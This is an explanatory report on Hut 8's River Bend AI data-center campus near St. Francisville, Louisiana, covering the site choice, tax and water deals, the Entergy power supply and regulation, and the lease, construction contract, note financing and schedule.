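# Hut 8's River Bend AI data-center campus in Louisiana: site, power and construction

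## The campus, the companies behind it and the choice of site

River Bend is a data-center campus under construction near St. Francisville, Louisiana, in West Feliciana Parish, north of Baton Rouge. Its buildings will hold servers that train and run artificial intelligence models. The developer, Hut 8, is a Miami company that started in bitcoin mining, which earns cryptocurrency by running large numbers of computers that use a lot of electricity. Construction began in 2025, and Hut 8 aims to have the first phase fully running in 2027.

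Five companies are involved in that phase. Hut 8 develops the campus and acts as landlord. Entergy Louisiana, a utility with more than a million electricity customers, supplies the power. Fluidstack, a cloud company that sells computing capacity for AI, rents the space. Google has promised to cover the rent and related charges if Fluidstack does not pay, an arrangement called a backstop. *Hut 8 Selects Southeast Louisiana*, the December 2025 announcement by the state agency Louisiana Economic Development, describes these four roles. The fifth company, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, will use the computers, according to 10/12 Industry Report's *West Feliciana is getting a $10M advance from Hut 8*.

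### Utility capacity and IT capacity

The first phase of River Bend has 330 megawatts (MW) of utility capacity and 245 MW of IT capacity. Utility capacity is the most power the utility has agreed to deliver to the site. IT capacity, or critical IT load, is the part of that power left for the computers after cooling, electrical losses and reserve. The other 85 MW runs chillers, pumps and lighting, is lost as heat in transformers and cables, or is kept unused as a safety margin.

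Entergy has to plan to supply 330 MW, of which Fluidstack can use only 245 MW for servers. That is about 1.35 MW of supply for each megawatt of computing. Both figures are planned maximums, and the campus's average energy use once it is running could be quite different.

### From farmland to an approved plan

Hut 8 applied to West Feliciana Parish for site-plan approval on 25 November 2024. The application, which the parish released with its *Notice to the Public* of the hearing, describes a plan to turn farmland into a 300 MW "tier III" data center, meaning one whose operators can service any component without shutting the computers down. Two steel-framed buildings totaling 900,000 square feet would house liquid-cooled servers built around GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing. Diesel generators with 48 hours of fuel on site would supply power during outages.

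The plan became public in December 2024. Lowe (2024), in *What we know about the $12B data center*, put Hut 8's spending on the first phase at $2.5 billion and the tenants' spending on computers and equipment at another $10 billion. The parish's planning commission took up the application on 6 January 2025, and it was approved that month. Hut 8 announced in its February update that it had secured 592 acres, according to the trade publication Data Center Dynamics. By then the company was describing the site as having 300 MW of utility capacity, with 200 MW for computing.

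Since early 2025, the design's utility capacity has risen by 30 MW and its IT capacity by 45 MW, raising the computers' share of the power from two thirds to about three quarters. Hut 8 must consider its tenants' hardware and its own cooling plant when setting that share, and a small change in it makes a large difference to rental income.

Sources give the site's size as 107, 611 or 592 acres. Lowe's figure of 107 acres is the full size of only one of the three tracts involved, the M/V Industrial tract along Highway 964. Hut 8's application covered about 611 acres: 84 from that tract, 500 from the neighbouring Mount Vernon tract and 27 from a third tract to the west. Its drawing labels the property line "preliminary", pending an ALTA survey, the detailed boundary survey that buyers and title insurers use in American land deals. The most likely explanation for the 592-acre figure is that the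 survey or the final negotiation cut 19 acres from the estimate, though Hut 8 has not confirmed this. Mugglehead's *Hut 8 Corp breaks ground on $2.5B AI data center in Louisiana* still used the older 611-acre figure after construction began.

Accounts also differ on what the campus was for. Early coverage in Data Center Dynamics described it as a site for both bitcoin mining and AI. In its application for parish approval, Hut 8 described only AI training, for which it would lease the building to a "hyperscale" tenant, one of the very large computing companies. Bitcoin mining may have been a fallback in case no such tenant signed, or trade reporters may have assumed mining was planned because of the company's history.

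Work started well before the state officially announced the project. According to 10/12 Industry Report's *Hut 8 breaks ground on massive data center north of Baton Rouge*, crews were already connecting the site to Highway 964 in 2025 when parish president Kenny Havard said the state had not yet made an announcement because it wanted to settle the details first. The formal announcement came in December 2025, about a year after the plan became public.

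### Why this site

Hut 8 has given two rather different accounts of its choice of site. One, in the state's announcement, describes a "power-first" approach, in which power comes before the customer and the rest of the business follows from it. The order of events is consistent with this account. The November 2024 application already specified a connection to Entergy's transmission system, when the tenant was still an unnamed company, and Fluidstack was not named until a year later. But talks with a customer may have run alongside the work on power, since a Hut 8 executive, Riley Trettel, spoke in 2025 of an undisclosed tenant that would bring $10 billion of equipment.

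The other account of why Hut 8 chose the site came in July 2026, when the Baton Rouge television station WBRZ asked about it directly. In *Hut 8, West Feliciana Parish President address concerns over new data center* (2026), Hailey Miller, who runs public affairs for Hut 8, cited the workforce, a "welcoming local government" and the right location. She did not mention power or taxes in the quoted answer.

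Entergy attributes the choice to price, and Phillip May, who heads Entergy Louisiana, said in the state's announcement that the company keeps some of the lowest electricity rates in the country. The state points to its incentives, mainly Act 730 of 2024, which gives data centers a rebate of state and local sales tax on equipment they buy or lease. The rebate is large for this campus because its computers cost several times as much as its buildings. Hut 8 also plans to use Quality Jobs, another state incentive program. These are good reasons to choose Louisiana, but they do little to explain the choice of West Feliciana because they would apply to many other sites in the state.

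The land itself helps explain the choice of site. The site and the neighbouring land to the north, south and west were zoned for heavy industry, with a paper mill next door to the south. Parish water and sewer lines were within reach, and Hut 8's layout includes an Entergy transmission right-of-way. Havard called the land "really the perfect fit".

The parish was also looking for this kind of investment. Its ten-year development plan, adopted in 2021, favours private investment without suburban housing, and Havard told Mugglehead that "we don't have to rely on rooftops". A data center suits that policy unusually well because it brings a large tax base and very few new residents.

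Hut 8's application, its answers to the press and the state's announcement include no information about rival sites or the price of the land. Without it, outsiders cannot tell whether West Feliciana won the project because of power, tax terms or speed.

The River Bend Nuclear Generating Station, which Entergy operates near St. Francisville, may also have influenced the choice of site. In December 2024 Havard told Lowe that the campus could draw on the station's spare capacity and so move faster than Meta's data center in Richland Parish, for which Entergy had to build new power plants. Hut 8's application describes only an ordinary connection to Entergy's transmission system, and the state's announcement does not tie the supply to the reactor either. Nuclear stations normally run close to full output and feed the whole grid, so they seldom have a block of unused power for a neighbour. The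 station may have helped indirectly, since big transmission lines run out from big power plants. Beyond that, the only evidence for its role is the remark by Havard, a local official, and the name it shares with the campus.

### The bargain over tax, water and jobs

The main local benefit is a payment in lieu of taxes (PILOT), a negotiated yearly payment that replaces ordinary property tax. In WBRZ's *W. Feliciana Parish unique deal with data center project* (2025), parish attorney Danny Garrett explained that the developer donates its property to a public industrial development board, which leases it back. Hut 8 is therefore the board's tenant on paper, as well as Fluidstack's landlord. The board's three members are the sheriff and the school superintendent, whose agencies receive part of the payment, and a former councilman.

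The parish assessor valued the whole project at $10 billion and counted $7.5 billion of it as taxable, which yields about $90 million a year in taxes. Mckendry, writing for the news service The Center Square, described the same deal as a 15-year, 25% discount on a normal annual bill of about $125 million. The two descriptions agree, apart from rounding. The parish was collecting $41 million a year in taxes when the state announced the project, Havard said in WJBO's *Parish Officials Say Data Center Will Generate Millions For West Feliciana* (2025).

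The $90 million is an estimate that depends on the assessed value of the buildings and the GPUs inside them. In October 2025 Garrett thought the first payment, due on 1 July 2027, could reach the full amount. By June 2026 Havard expected about $60 million, with the rest to follow once the first phase is complete. A delay in installing servers would lower the payment further. Garrett also warned that the sum is subject to depreciation, and GPUs lose value quickly. The St. Francisville Democrat (2026) reported that a state legislator, Jeremy LaCombe, nevertheless told a committee that the parish would receive $90 million in each of the 15 years. That would require replacing the chips regularly or expanding the campus. LaCombe was speaking in support of a bill that would let the parish, the school board and the sheriff pass some of the money back to property owners as tax credits. The committee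 backed it 13 to 0 in April 2026.

In June 2026 the parish council and the development board accepted a $10 million advance on the regular payments that begin in 2027. Hut 8 paid it in July: $5.3 million for the schools, $3.9 million for the parish government and $800,000 for the sheriff. The advance is an interest-free loan, which the parish will repay out of the first regular payment. Much of it went to staff. According to WBRZ's *How Hut 8's $10 million pre-payment to West Feliciana Parish was spent* (2026), school employees got $7,000 each and the sheriff's 75 employees will get $8,000 each, while the parish has set some of its share aside for roads. If the project stalled before the first regular payment, the parish would have spent money it had expected to repay from the project.

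The parish made a closed cooling system a condition of the project. Havard told Mckendry that without one "this project would have never happened". Many data centers use evaporating water for cooling, so they need a constant supply. In a closed system, the same liquid circulates between servers and chillers, which saves water but generally uses more electricity. Miller told WBRZ that trucks will bring the coolant from outside the area and that it will circulate for four to seven years before contractors replace it. Municipal water will serve only toilets, sinks and fire protection.

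Hut 8 is separately paying for $16 million of work on the parish water system, which some coverage has conflated with the cooling loop. Part of the money pays for a dedicated line to the campus, sized so that residents keep their water pressure if the data center has a fire. The rest should add capacity for the wider parish. Louisiana Economic Development's *Hut 8 Commits $16 Million to Expand Water Infrastructure* puts the potential beneficiaries at more than 4,000 households and 200 employers. In its own announcement, Hut 8 (2026) cited Census tables of households and businesses, so these figures appear to be parish-wide totals, not counts of the connections that the work will improve.

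Job figures have varied with the date and the number of phases counted. The Baton Rouge Business Report's *Hut 8’s West Feliciana data center*, from February 2026, gives the highest figure for permanent jobs but does not specify which phases that figure covers.

| Date | Source | Construction jobs | Permanent jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2024 | Hut 8's application to West Feliciana Parish | "thousands", direct and indirect | more than 50 |
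| Dec 2024 | Lowe | 1,500 to 2,000 at peak | "hundreds" |
| Dec 2025 | Louisiana Economic Development | about 1,000 at peak | at least 75, first phase |
| Feb 2026 | Baton Rouge Business Report | 1,000 | 200 |
| June 2026 | 10/12 Industry Report | about 1,200 at full scale | not given |
| July 2026 | Hut 8, to WBRZ | about 900 per phase | about 200 over two phases |

The best figures for the first phase alone are about 1,000 construction jobs at the peak and 75 permanent ones. Officials estimate that the property-tax discount is worth more than $30 million a year, or over $400,000 a year for each permanent job, before counting the sales-tax rebate. That would be a very poor deal as a jobs program, but the parish justifies the discount by the revenue it expects. Three quarters of a huge tax bill is better than all of a small one, provided that Hut 8 would have gone elsewhere without the discount,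 which nobody outside the negotiations can check. The sales-tax break also reduces local revenue, because it covers local as well as state sales tax. Havard told Mckendry that this was why the parish leaned so heavily on the PILOT, and officials could not estimate how much revenue the break will take away.

### Objections and a political donation

The best-documented critic is the Alliance for Affordable Energy, a Louisiana group that follows utility policy. Its director, Logan Burke, told WBRZ in July 2026 that there "hasn't been much transparency about this project" and asked whether the utility intends to serve so much demand. The group also argues that data centers come to places like Louisiana for the tax breaks. The record supports Burke's complaint about secrecy fairly well. The council took up the PILOT at an emergency meeting on a Friday evening in October 2025, and the sheriff,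 Brian Spillman, said afterwards that officials had discussed it for some time but had not been free to talk about it publicly.

Havard has acknowledged that concerns about electricity, water and noise are valid in general. The response to concerns about noise is that the site is next to a paper mill and about two and a quarter miles from the nearest house. But Hut 8's application lists the land to the east as zoned residential, so houses could eventually be built closer. Miller said Hut 8 was conducting noise studies and would address any problems found.

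St. Francisville has its own police and fire departments but gets no share of the PILOT. Mayor Andy D'Aquilla said in WBRZ's *Per current $100m Hut 8 agreement with parish* that the town was doing fine but could certainly use some of the money, and that no talks had taken place. Havard replied that the town had made no formal request and that the parish would help if the town needed anything.

In October 2026, *Hut 8 donated to Gov. Landry's PAC* (Hawkins, 2026) reported that a company with ties to Hut 8 had given money to a political action committee affiliated with Governor Jeff Landry. The donation came a little over three months before Landry joined Hut 8's chief executive, Asher Genoot, at a groundbreaking ceremony on 5 October. WBRZ's *Firm with Hut 8 ties donated $25K to Gov. Landry's PAC* (2026) gave the amount as $25,000 and listed US Data Mining Group Inc. and Cajun PAC II among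 the subjects of its story. In July 2025, Cajun PAC II and Landry's campaign committee both signed the joint fundraising agreement of LA First Fund '25 (2025). Hut 8 is also connected to the president's family through American Bitcoin, a mining venture launched with Donald Trump Jr. and Eric Trump (Weiss, 2025, *Trump sons launch new Bitcoin mining business called ‘American Bitcoin’*).

The timing suggests that the money did not buy the project's approval. By the summer of 2026, the parish had long since approved the site and agreed to the PILOT, the legislature had passed the sales-tax rebate two years earlier, and Landry had publicly welcomed the campus the previous December. The money could still have been given with later decisions in mind, since a company that hopes to expand a campus has reasons to stay on good terms with the governor.

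## Grid connection and power from Entergy

Entergy has agreed to supply the first phase with up to 330 MW. That power cannot be delivered until Entergy and Hut 8 finish the equipment that connects the campus to the transmission grid. In August 2026, less than a year before the first data hall was due, crews were still putting up the substation's steel.

### From request to energization

A company that wants hundreds of megawatts from Entergy Louisiana starts by telling the utility where the site is, how much power it needs and how quickly its demand will grow. Entergy's engineers then model the grid with the new load to check that lines will not overload and voltage will hold steady, even when a line or a power plant fails. Entergy belongs to MISO, which runs the grid across much of the central United States, so larger changes to the network also go through MISO's planning process. Hut 8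 has not said when it made its request, but it had probably done so by November 2024, when its application to the parish specified a transmission connection.

If the study shows that the grid can carry the load, the customer and the utility sign a service agreement. The published power figure for River Bend changed late in this process. Blockspace's *Hut 8 Q3 earnings* still listed a 300 MW site in November 2025, and on 17 December Hut 8 (2025) announced that it had secured an initial 330 MW. Neither Hut 8 nor Entergy has said when they signed the agreement.

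A large customer usually connects to the grid through a switchyard and a substation. Circuit breakers in the switchyard connect the transmission line to the customer and can cut the customer off within a fraction of a second if there is a fault. Transformers in the substation lower the voltage so that the campus can distribute power to its buildings. Utilities usually own the switchyard, and large customers often own the substation. At River Bend, crews began erecting steel for the substation in mid-July 2026, about six weeks after they started on the main structure, according to Hut 8's August earnings call (2026).

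The study may also show that Entergy must strengthen lines far from the site, which can take longer than building the data center. Entergy has announced no such upgrades for River Bend. The transmission right-of-way in Hut 8's layout suggests that the new connection will be short, but upgrades could still be needed elsewhere. In the risk warnings attached to its lease announcement, Hut 8 mentioned transmission and generation limits only as a risk to expanding the campus, which suggests it did not expect them to delay the first 330 MW.

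The last step is energization, in which technicians test the transformers and fault-detecting relays, then Entergy closes the breakers to bring grid power to the campus. Contractors then test each data hall under an artificial load before the tenant moves in. On the August call, Hut 8's head of investor relations asked its chief executive, Asher Genoot, about the milestones before energization. Genoot described the foundations, steel and concrete but gave no date. Entergy expects the data center to start operating by the second quarter of 2027, so the substation probably needs power by early spring.

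### The terms of the 330 MW agreement

The size of the supply is public, but most of the commercial terms are not.

| Term | What is public |
|---|---|
| Utility capacity | 330 MW for the first phase |
| Length | Undisclosed; Fluidstack's lease runs for 15 years |
| Price | Undisclosed |
| Minimum bill, owed even if the campus uses little power | Undisclosed |
| Campus substation | Hut 8's subsidiary is financing it; cost undisclosed |
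| Entergy's switchyard and any grid upgrades | Cost and payer undisclosed |
| Energization date | Undisclosed |

A Hut 8 subsidiary sold $3.25 billion of notes in 2026. The proceeds will pay for the data center "and the related substation", according to both the law firm Milbank (2026) and Hut 8's own announcement. The subsidiary is therefore raising the money for at least the campus's own substation. Entergy could still be paying for equipment on its side of the connection and recovering the cost through rates.

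The price of power matters more to Fluidstack than to Hut 8 because the tenant pays the operating costs under the lease. Genoot told investors in Hut 8's *HUT Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2026) that the company's contracted income has no exposure to short-term swings in power prices. If the campus drew its full 330 MW all year, each extra cent per kilowatt-hour would add about $29 million to the annual bill. Google's backstop covers "pass-through obligations" as well as rent, so it would also cover the power bill if those obligations include electricity.

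### What 330 MW amounts to

Computing accounts for 74% of the 330 MW. Since the first design, Hut 8 has added 45 MW of computing and cut the power set aside for everything else from 100 MW to 85 MW. The company may have found a more efficient cooling design, or the first plan may have included a larger reserve. The first lease at Beacon Point, Hut 8's other AI campus, has 352 MW of IT capacity from 500 MW of utility capacity, or 70%.

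These percentages compare capacities and do not measure efficiency. The usual measure of efficiency is power usage effectiveness (PUE), the total energy a site uses divided by the energy its computers use. With every computer at full power and a PUE of 1.2, River Bend would draw 294 MW, leaving 36 MW to spare. At a PUE of 1.35, it would need essentially the whole supply. Spare power would be lowest on hot afternoons, when chillers use the most electricity.

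Running continuously at 330 MW, the campus would use about 2.9 million megawatt-hours a year. Actual use will be lower, since it will not run at its limit all year. That maximum would supply about 200,000 average Louisiana homes, which each use roughly 14 to 15 megawatt-hours a year; the parish has a little over 4,000 households. It is also about a third of what the nearby River Bend nuclear station can produce. The campus's maximum demand equals only 1.4% of the generating capacity of Entergy's parent company, which has about 24,000 MW across four states.

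Sudden changes in demand may be harder to handle than total demand. At a May 2026 conference held by the state's utility regulator, Andy Kowalczyk of the Southern Renewable Energy Association warned that a data center's load could drop by 300 or 400 MW when AI training stops. The entire load of River Bend's first phase falls in that range. Entergy and Hut 8 have not said whether their agreement limits how fast the campus may change its demand.

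### Did Entergy need new power plants?

Entergy said in its December 2025 announcement that its November outlooks, which are forecasts for investors of things like sales, spending and profit, had "contemplated" the River Bend agreement. T&D World's *Hut 8 Selects Entergy, Southeast Louisiana* says the outlooks reflected the agreement. Entergy was telling investors not to add River Bend's revenue to the growth it had already forecast. The statement doesn't cover which power plants would supply the campus or whether Entergy had enough of them.

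The first phase will almost certainly rely on existing plants, purchased power and plants Entergy had already planned, rather than a new plant built for it. A large gas plant normally takes several years to approve and build, and Entergy announced the 330 MW supply only about 18 months before operations were due. As other demand grows, Entergy may need to replace the capacity used by the campus sooner than it otherwise would.

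Louisiana's regulator also has a minimum-capacity rule requiring Entergy to show that it can serve its customers as a whole, according to Citizen Portal's *LPSC consultant outlines minimum‑capacity rule and fast‑track interconnection steps* (2025), an AI-generated summary of testimony to a state Senate task force. The rule applies to Entergy's overall supply, so the utility could meet it without assigning a particular plant to River Bend.

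### The regulator and the Lightning directive

The Louisiana Public Service Commission, which has five elected members, regulates Entergy Louisiana's rates. It also decides whether the utility may build major power plants and charge customers for them, a decision called certification. Before seeking certification, a utility must normally test its proposal against competing offers under a policy called the Market Based Mechanism. Biz New Orleans' *LPSC Fast Tracks Approvals for Large Projects* describes the policy as a way to ensure that major additions are cost-effective.

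On 17 December 2025, the day Hut 8 announced its lease, the commission voted 4 to 1 to adopt a faster process, the "Lightning" directive, named after an executive order by Governor Jeff Landry. Tomich (2025) reported in *Louisiana adopts ‘lightning speed’ process to power data centers* that the directive lets utilities skip competitive bidding for some projects that serve large customers. It also sets an eight-month timetable for the commission's decision. Lane Sisung, who works for the commission, said at the May conference that just issuing the requests for bids and collecting responses can take up to a year.

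To qualify, the customer must sign an electric service agreement of 15 years, according to WWNO (2025), or 10 years, according to The Center Square. The Center Square also reported that revenue must cover at least half of fixed costs. It said companies no longer have to meet these criteria, which seems to be a misreading.

The directive does not remove the need for certification. In the conference transcript, *Nonbinding Guidelines Related to Large Load Customers* (Louisiana Public Service Commission, 2026), Sisung stressed that utilities must still explain how they will serve a new load and the commission must judge whether the costs are in the public interest. Commission staff also wrote guidelines on what a utility should show, but a utility may depart from them if it explains why.

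River Bend's first phase probably did not go through this process. Entergy is most likely serving it under existing rules, without a separate certification case, though neither Entergy nor Hut 8 has confirmed this. The directive covers proposals for new generation and transmission, and neither company has announced any for the first phase. Entergy had also included the agreement in its forecasts a month before the vote. In a Lightning case described in a legal notice in the Madison Journal, Entergy asked the commission to certify specific generation and transmission resources for a new customer in northeast Louisiana. River Bend is in West Feliciana, a different part of the state, and the December announcements by Hut 8 and Entergy do not mention any such case.

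The rules could differ for later phases. Commissioner Davante Lewis, who voted against the directive, said in May that the Louisiana Public Service Commission was working toward "large-load tariffs", or standard terms for how major users pay, according to BIZ Magazine. The commission has also opened a proceeding on private electrical networks, through which generators could serve large new loads. Federal regulators have considered taking authority over how large customers connect to the grid, a move the commission opposes.

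### Who pays

Critics of the Lightning directive argue that households will subsidize data centers. Before the vote, Paul Arbaje, an analyst at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, warned in *Louisiana Regulators Try to Shut Public Out of Data Center Policymaking* (2025) that other customers could cover up to 50% of the electricity costs. This follows from the financial test, because if a data center's payments cover only half of a plant's fixed costs, others have to pay the rest.

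After the vote, Arbaje (2026) said in *Louisiana’s New Policy Allows Even More Data Center Costs to be Passed* that the public's share could exceed half. This could happen, for example, if the contract ends before the plant is paid off. If a plant has level costs over 30 years, and a data center covers half of them for 15 years and then leaves, the data center will have paid only a quarter of the total. The actual share would depend on the contract and on whether another customer took over the capacity.

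In the northeast Louisiana case, Entergy says in its filing that it expects no additional cost to existing customers, because the new customer will contribute to construction costs and pay a standard rate for large, steady loads. For River Bend, Entergy has offered only a general assurance from Phillip May, its Louisiana chief, that such investment creates "long-term value for our customers and communities".

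Critics also object to how the commission adopted the directive. According to the Alliance for Affordable Energy's *Letter Regarding Lightning Directive* (2026), commissioners and staff circulated a draft without making it public, and the agenda described the directive in only one line. The group contends that the adoption was illegal and violated the state constitution. The Pelican Institute's *LPSC Public Comment December 17 2025* (2025) also noted private discussions before the vote, although it called the goal of a faster process understandable. At the same meeting, the commission deferred Lewis's proposal to define how large customers share costs, according to WBRZ's *Louisiana Public Service Commission passes proposal allowing data centers to come online* (2025).

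These objections to the directive are serious, but they apply less to River Bend's first phase, which does not appear to depend on the directive, so a successful legal challenge would probably leave the 330 MW agreement intact. Whether that agreement is good for other customers depends mainly on its price. A large, steady customer can lower everyone's bills by sharing the fixed cost of the grid, but it can raise them if it pays less than Entergy must spend to replace the capacity it uses. Without a strong minimum bill, other customers could also have to pay for equipment that a half-empty campus no longer needs. Both the price and the minimum bill are secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether the agreement will raise or lower other customers' bills overall.

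### Signs of trouble

The main transformers are the first thing to watch, and they should be on their foundations around the start of 2027 to leave time for installation and testing. Genoot said in May 2026 that Hut 8 had ordered all the long-lead equipment for both of its AI campuses, but gave no delivery dates. In recent years, large transformers have often taken two years or more to arrive, and a damaged or faulty unit is hard to replace quickly.

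Substation work could also fall behind even if the transformers arrive on time. After the steel is up, crews still have to install breakers, cables and control equipment, and Entergy has to finish its side of the connection. If Hut 8 is still describing work on steel and foundations when it reports its 2026 results early next year, energization in the spring will look doubtful.

Hut 8 has not published an energization date, so a missed one will be harder to spot. Signs of a delay would include a switch from "second quarter" to a vaguer target, an announcement that Entergy will supply only part of the 330 MW at first, or an application to run temporary generators. The diesel generators in Hut 8's parish application are for outages and have 48 hours of fuel on site, so they could not power the campus for long if the grid connection were late.

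## Building the first phase: contracts, money and schedule

On 16 December 2025 Hut 8 signed a contract to build River Bend's first phase, and the next day it announced the lease with Fluidstack. In April 2026 a subsidiary borrowed almost the whole cost of the work. The borrowed money pays the builder, and rent from the finished halls repays the lenders. A long construction delay would therefore affect both the tenant and the lenders.

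### The lease and Google's backstop

Fluidstack has leased 245 MW of IT capacity for 15 years for a total rent of $7.0 billion, including annual increases of 3%. The lease is triple-net, so the tenant also pays operating costs, taxes and insurance. On Hut 8's May 2026 earnings call, chief executive Asher Genoot said the landlord's only expenses are the building's structure and the landscaping. More than 99.9% of the rent should remain after those expenses, before interest and head-office costs.

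If every hall starts on the same day, the $7.0 billion total implies a first-year rent of about $376 million. That is $31 million a month, or $128 a month for each kilowatt of IT capacity. This estimate uses fifteen yearly payments that grow by 3% a year, which add up to about 18.6 times the first payment ((1.03¹⁵ − 1) ÷ 0.03 ≈ 18.6). By the fifteenth year, the rent would be about $569 million.

The halls will open one after another. When Hut 8 announced the lease, it forecast $6.9 billion of operating income from it, at an average of $454 million a year, which implies slightly more than 15 years. That would make sense if each hall has its own 15-year term, starting when Fluidstack takes it over.

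Genoot described Hut 8's leases as "take-or-pay", with no termination for convenience. Fluidstack must pay for finished space even if it has no use for it, and cannot leave just because its plans change. Large leases often let a tenant cancel if the landlord misses a final deadline by many months, but the lease announcement does not mention whether Fluidstack has that right.

Three five-year renewal options could raise the total to $17.7 billion, roughly what the rent would produce if it kept growing at 3% a year for 30 years. The extra money is not contracted, and Google's backstop covers only the first 15 years.

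Google's backstop makes the lease so valuable to lenders because Fluidstack, the tenant, is far smaller than Google, whose parent, Alphabet, is rated AA+, one step below the top credit rating. But Google has promised only to cover Fluidstack's debts, and not to finish the building. If Hut 8 is late with a hall, Fluidstack presumably owes no rent on it yet, so Google would have nothing to pay.

When Hut 8 announced the lease, it also expected to run the finished data center for Fluidstack under a separate services agreement, which the two companies had not yet signed. It expected Google to also backstop the payments under that agreement.

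### Who is building it

The main contractor is Jacobs, a large American engineering company. Jacobs is responsible for design, purchasing, construction and testing, according to King & Spalding (2026), the law firm that negotiated the contract for Hut 8. Jacobs hired Vertiv to supply a complete set of power and cooling equipment based on OneCore, Vertiv's largely prefabricated data-center system. Factories can assemble this equipment while crews are still pouring concrete, which helps explain why Hut 8 plans so little time between the first steel and the first working hall.

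Hut 8 described Jacobs's role differently in its lease announcement, as "EPCM" (engineering, procurement and construction management). An EPCM contractor normally manages the work on behalf of the owner, who carries most of the risk of delays and higher costs, while a design-build contractor normally has to deliver the finished building itself. King & Spalding (2025) called the contract a design-build agreement the day after Hut 8 signed it, and this description is more authoritative because the firm drafted the contract.

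That helps Hut 8, but how much depends on terms that are not public. Jacobs would bear most cost overruns under a fixed price, whereas Hut 8's subsidiary would bear them if the price follows actual costs. Genoot said in May that contractors on both of Hut 8's AI campuses have delivery obligations that match the company's promises to customers. If so, Jacobs may owe compensation when Hut 8 owes it to Fluidstack, though such compensation is usually capped.

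### Why notes replaced the bank loan

When Hut 8 announced the lease, it expected J.P. Morgan and Goldman Sachs to arrange a construction loan for up to 85% of the project's cost. The banks had agreed on some of the main terms but had not signed. By the end of April, the company had dropped the loan and sold $3.25 billion of notes, a form of bond, to large investors.

Sean Glennan, Hut 8's chief financial officer, described on the May call how the offers had changed. The loan would have charged SOFR, a benchmark interest rate that moves with the market, plus 2.25 percentage points. The company later improved the offer to 90% of the cost, at SOFR plus 2.40 points. As more bond investors became interested in data centers, the company found it could cover about 95% by issuing notes at a fixed rate of 6.192%.

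| | First loan offer | Later loan offer | Notes sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of cost | About 85% | About 90% | About 95% |
| Interest | SOFR + 2.25 points | SOFR + 2.40 points | 6.192%, fixed |
| Hut 8's own share, on a cost of $3.4 billion | About $510 million | About $340 million | About $170 million |

The last row is an estimate. If $3.25 billion is 95% of the cost, the project costs about $3.4 billion, and moving from the first offer to the notes cut Hut 8's own contribution by two thirds. Hut 8 (2026) also announced that about $184 million of the notes' proceeds would go back to the parent company to reimburse what it had already spent on the project.

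The other big advantage is the length of the notes. Genoot said many deals in the industry last three to five years, after which the developer must borrow again at the market rate. The River Bend notes last 16.5 years, long enough to cover construction and the 15-year lease, and the rent should repay them in full. They are also non-recourse, so if the project fails, noteholders can claim the subsidiary's assets but cannot pursue the parent for the rest.

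Hut 8 gave up some flexibility in return. It cannot pay off the notes early to take advantage of lower interest rates. A loan at SOFR plus 2.40 points would have been cheaper, before fees, whenever SOFR was below about 3.8%. The subsidiary also received all the money from the notes at once, whereas a builder normally draws a construction loan in stages, so it pays interest on cash it has not yet spent. Glennan said interest earned on that cash offsets much of the expense.

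The notes look like the better choice for Hut 8. It has two large campuses to build and limited money of its own, so a small saving on interest would not have justified tying up another few hundred million dollars in one of them.

S&P and Fitch both rated the notes BBB−, the lowest investment-grade rating. Fitch rated notes from Cipher, another bitcoin miner, three steps lower, mainly because of an aggressive schedule for a Texas data center with Fluidstack among its tenants, according to Blockspace's *Credit agency Fitch rates Cipher Mining’s $1.4 billion secured notes at ‘BB-‘* (2025). Cipher had to pay 7.125% interest. Fitch evidently saw less risk in River Bend as a whole, but a rating also reflects the lease, the guarantee and the terms of the debt, so the gap does not measure construction risk alone.

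### What the building costs

Hut 8 told investors to expect construction to cost $9 million to $11 million per megawatt. For 245 MW of IT capacity, that comes to $2.2 billion to $2.7 billion, in line with the $2.5 billion quoted when the plan became public. The rest of the $3.4 billion probably covers the substation, fees, reserves and interest during construction. Interest alone is about $17 million a month, or about $235 million between the sale of the notes and the end of June 2027.

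Figures of $10 billion or more for the first phase include the servers, which Hut 8 does not buy. They are useful for estimating local taxes but of little use for judging whether Hut 8 has enough money to finish.

Hut 8, the parent company, says the notes fully fund the project and it expects to add no money. If the work costs less than planned, Hut 8 can take the surplus once the data center is operating. If it costs more, the first protections are any reserve for overruns and Jacobs's contract. If those weren't enough, Hut 8 would have to add money or risk a lease worth $7.0 billion. It would almost certainly add the money, whatever its legal obligations, as long as it had the cash.

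### What a month's delay costs

If every hall were a month late, Hut 8 would go without about $31 million of rent. A delay to a single 49 MW hall, a fifth of the total, would cost about $6 million a month. Some of this income may only be postponed, since a 15-year term that starts a month late should end a month late, but the interest is due either way. The subsidiary set aside part of the proceeds as a reserve for debt payments, but its size is not public.

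The repayment schedule leaves some room for construction delays. Proximo's *Hut 8 prices $3.25bn US data centre notes* (2026) reports that repayment of principal begins in May 2028, about five months after the last hall is due. In equal installments, principal and interest would come to roughly $335 million a year, against first-year rent of $376 million. The actual installments may start lower and grow with the rent, but if they are equal, a campus with a fifth of its halls unfinished would collect about $300 million a year, too little to cover the payments. A year's delay could put the subsidiary in financial trouble, though a delay of two or three months would only be embarrassing.

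Hut 8 may also have to compensate Fluidstack for delays. Genoot mentioned delay damages in May but said they "are not the issue. The issue is credibility." He did not give an amount.

The companies waiting for the computers have more to lose. If the campus holds $10 billion of equipment with a useful life of five years, that equipment loses about $167 million of value each month it sits idle, more than five times the rent. Anthropic would also lose the sales it could have made with it. Genoot said an executive at a large computing company had similarly told him that the price of a data center matters little next to the risk of leaving tens of billions of dollars of chips unused. The loss at River Bend would be smaller if Fluidstack could install the chips elsewhere or postpone their delivery, but spare space with hundreds of megawatts of power is hard to find, which is why the tenant signed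 this lease.

### The schedule so far

In November 2025, Genoot said the campus was on track to operate in late 2026, according to TodayOnChain's summary of a report by the news site The Block. Six weeks later, the lease announcement gave a later date for the first data hall, the second quarter of 2027.

| Date | Promise or event | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | West Feliciana Parish approves the original plan | Site work began that year |
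| November 2025 | Hut 8 expects operations in late 2026 | Replaced by a 2027 date in December 2025 |
| December 2025 | Hut 8 expects a bank loan for up to 85% of the cost | Notes for about 95% closed on 30 April 2026 |
| December 2025 | First data hall due in the second quarter of 2027 | Still the target in September 2026 |
| December 2025 | Other halls due over the rest of 2027 | Still the plan in May 2026 |
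| June 2026 | Crews begin erecting the building's steel | Under way in August 2026 |

The first hall is about half a year behind the schedule in the November statement, and the full campus is about a year behind. Hut 8 spent much of that time finding a tenant. It had no signed customer in November, and its shares fell by as much as 13% when it reported its results without naming one. Mark Palmer, an analyst at the investment firm Benchmark, called the fall "short-sighted and unwarranted" because the company could wait for a good deal. The value of the lease suggests that Palmer was right about waiting.

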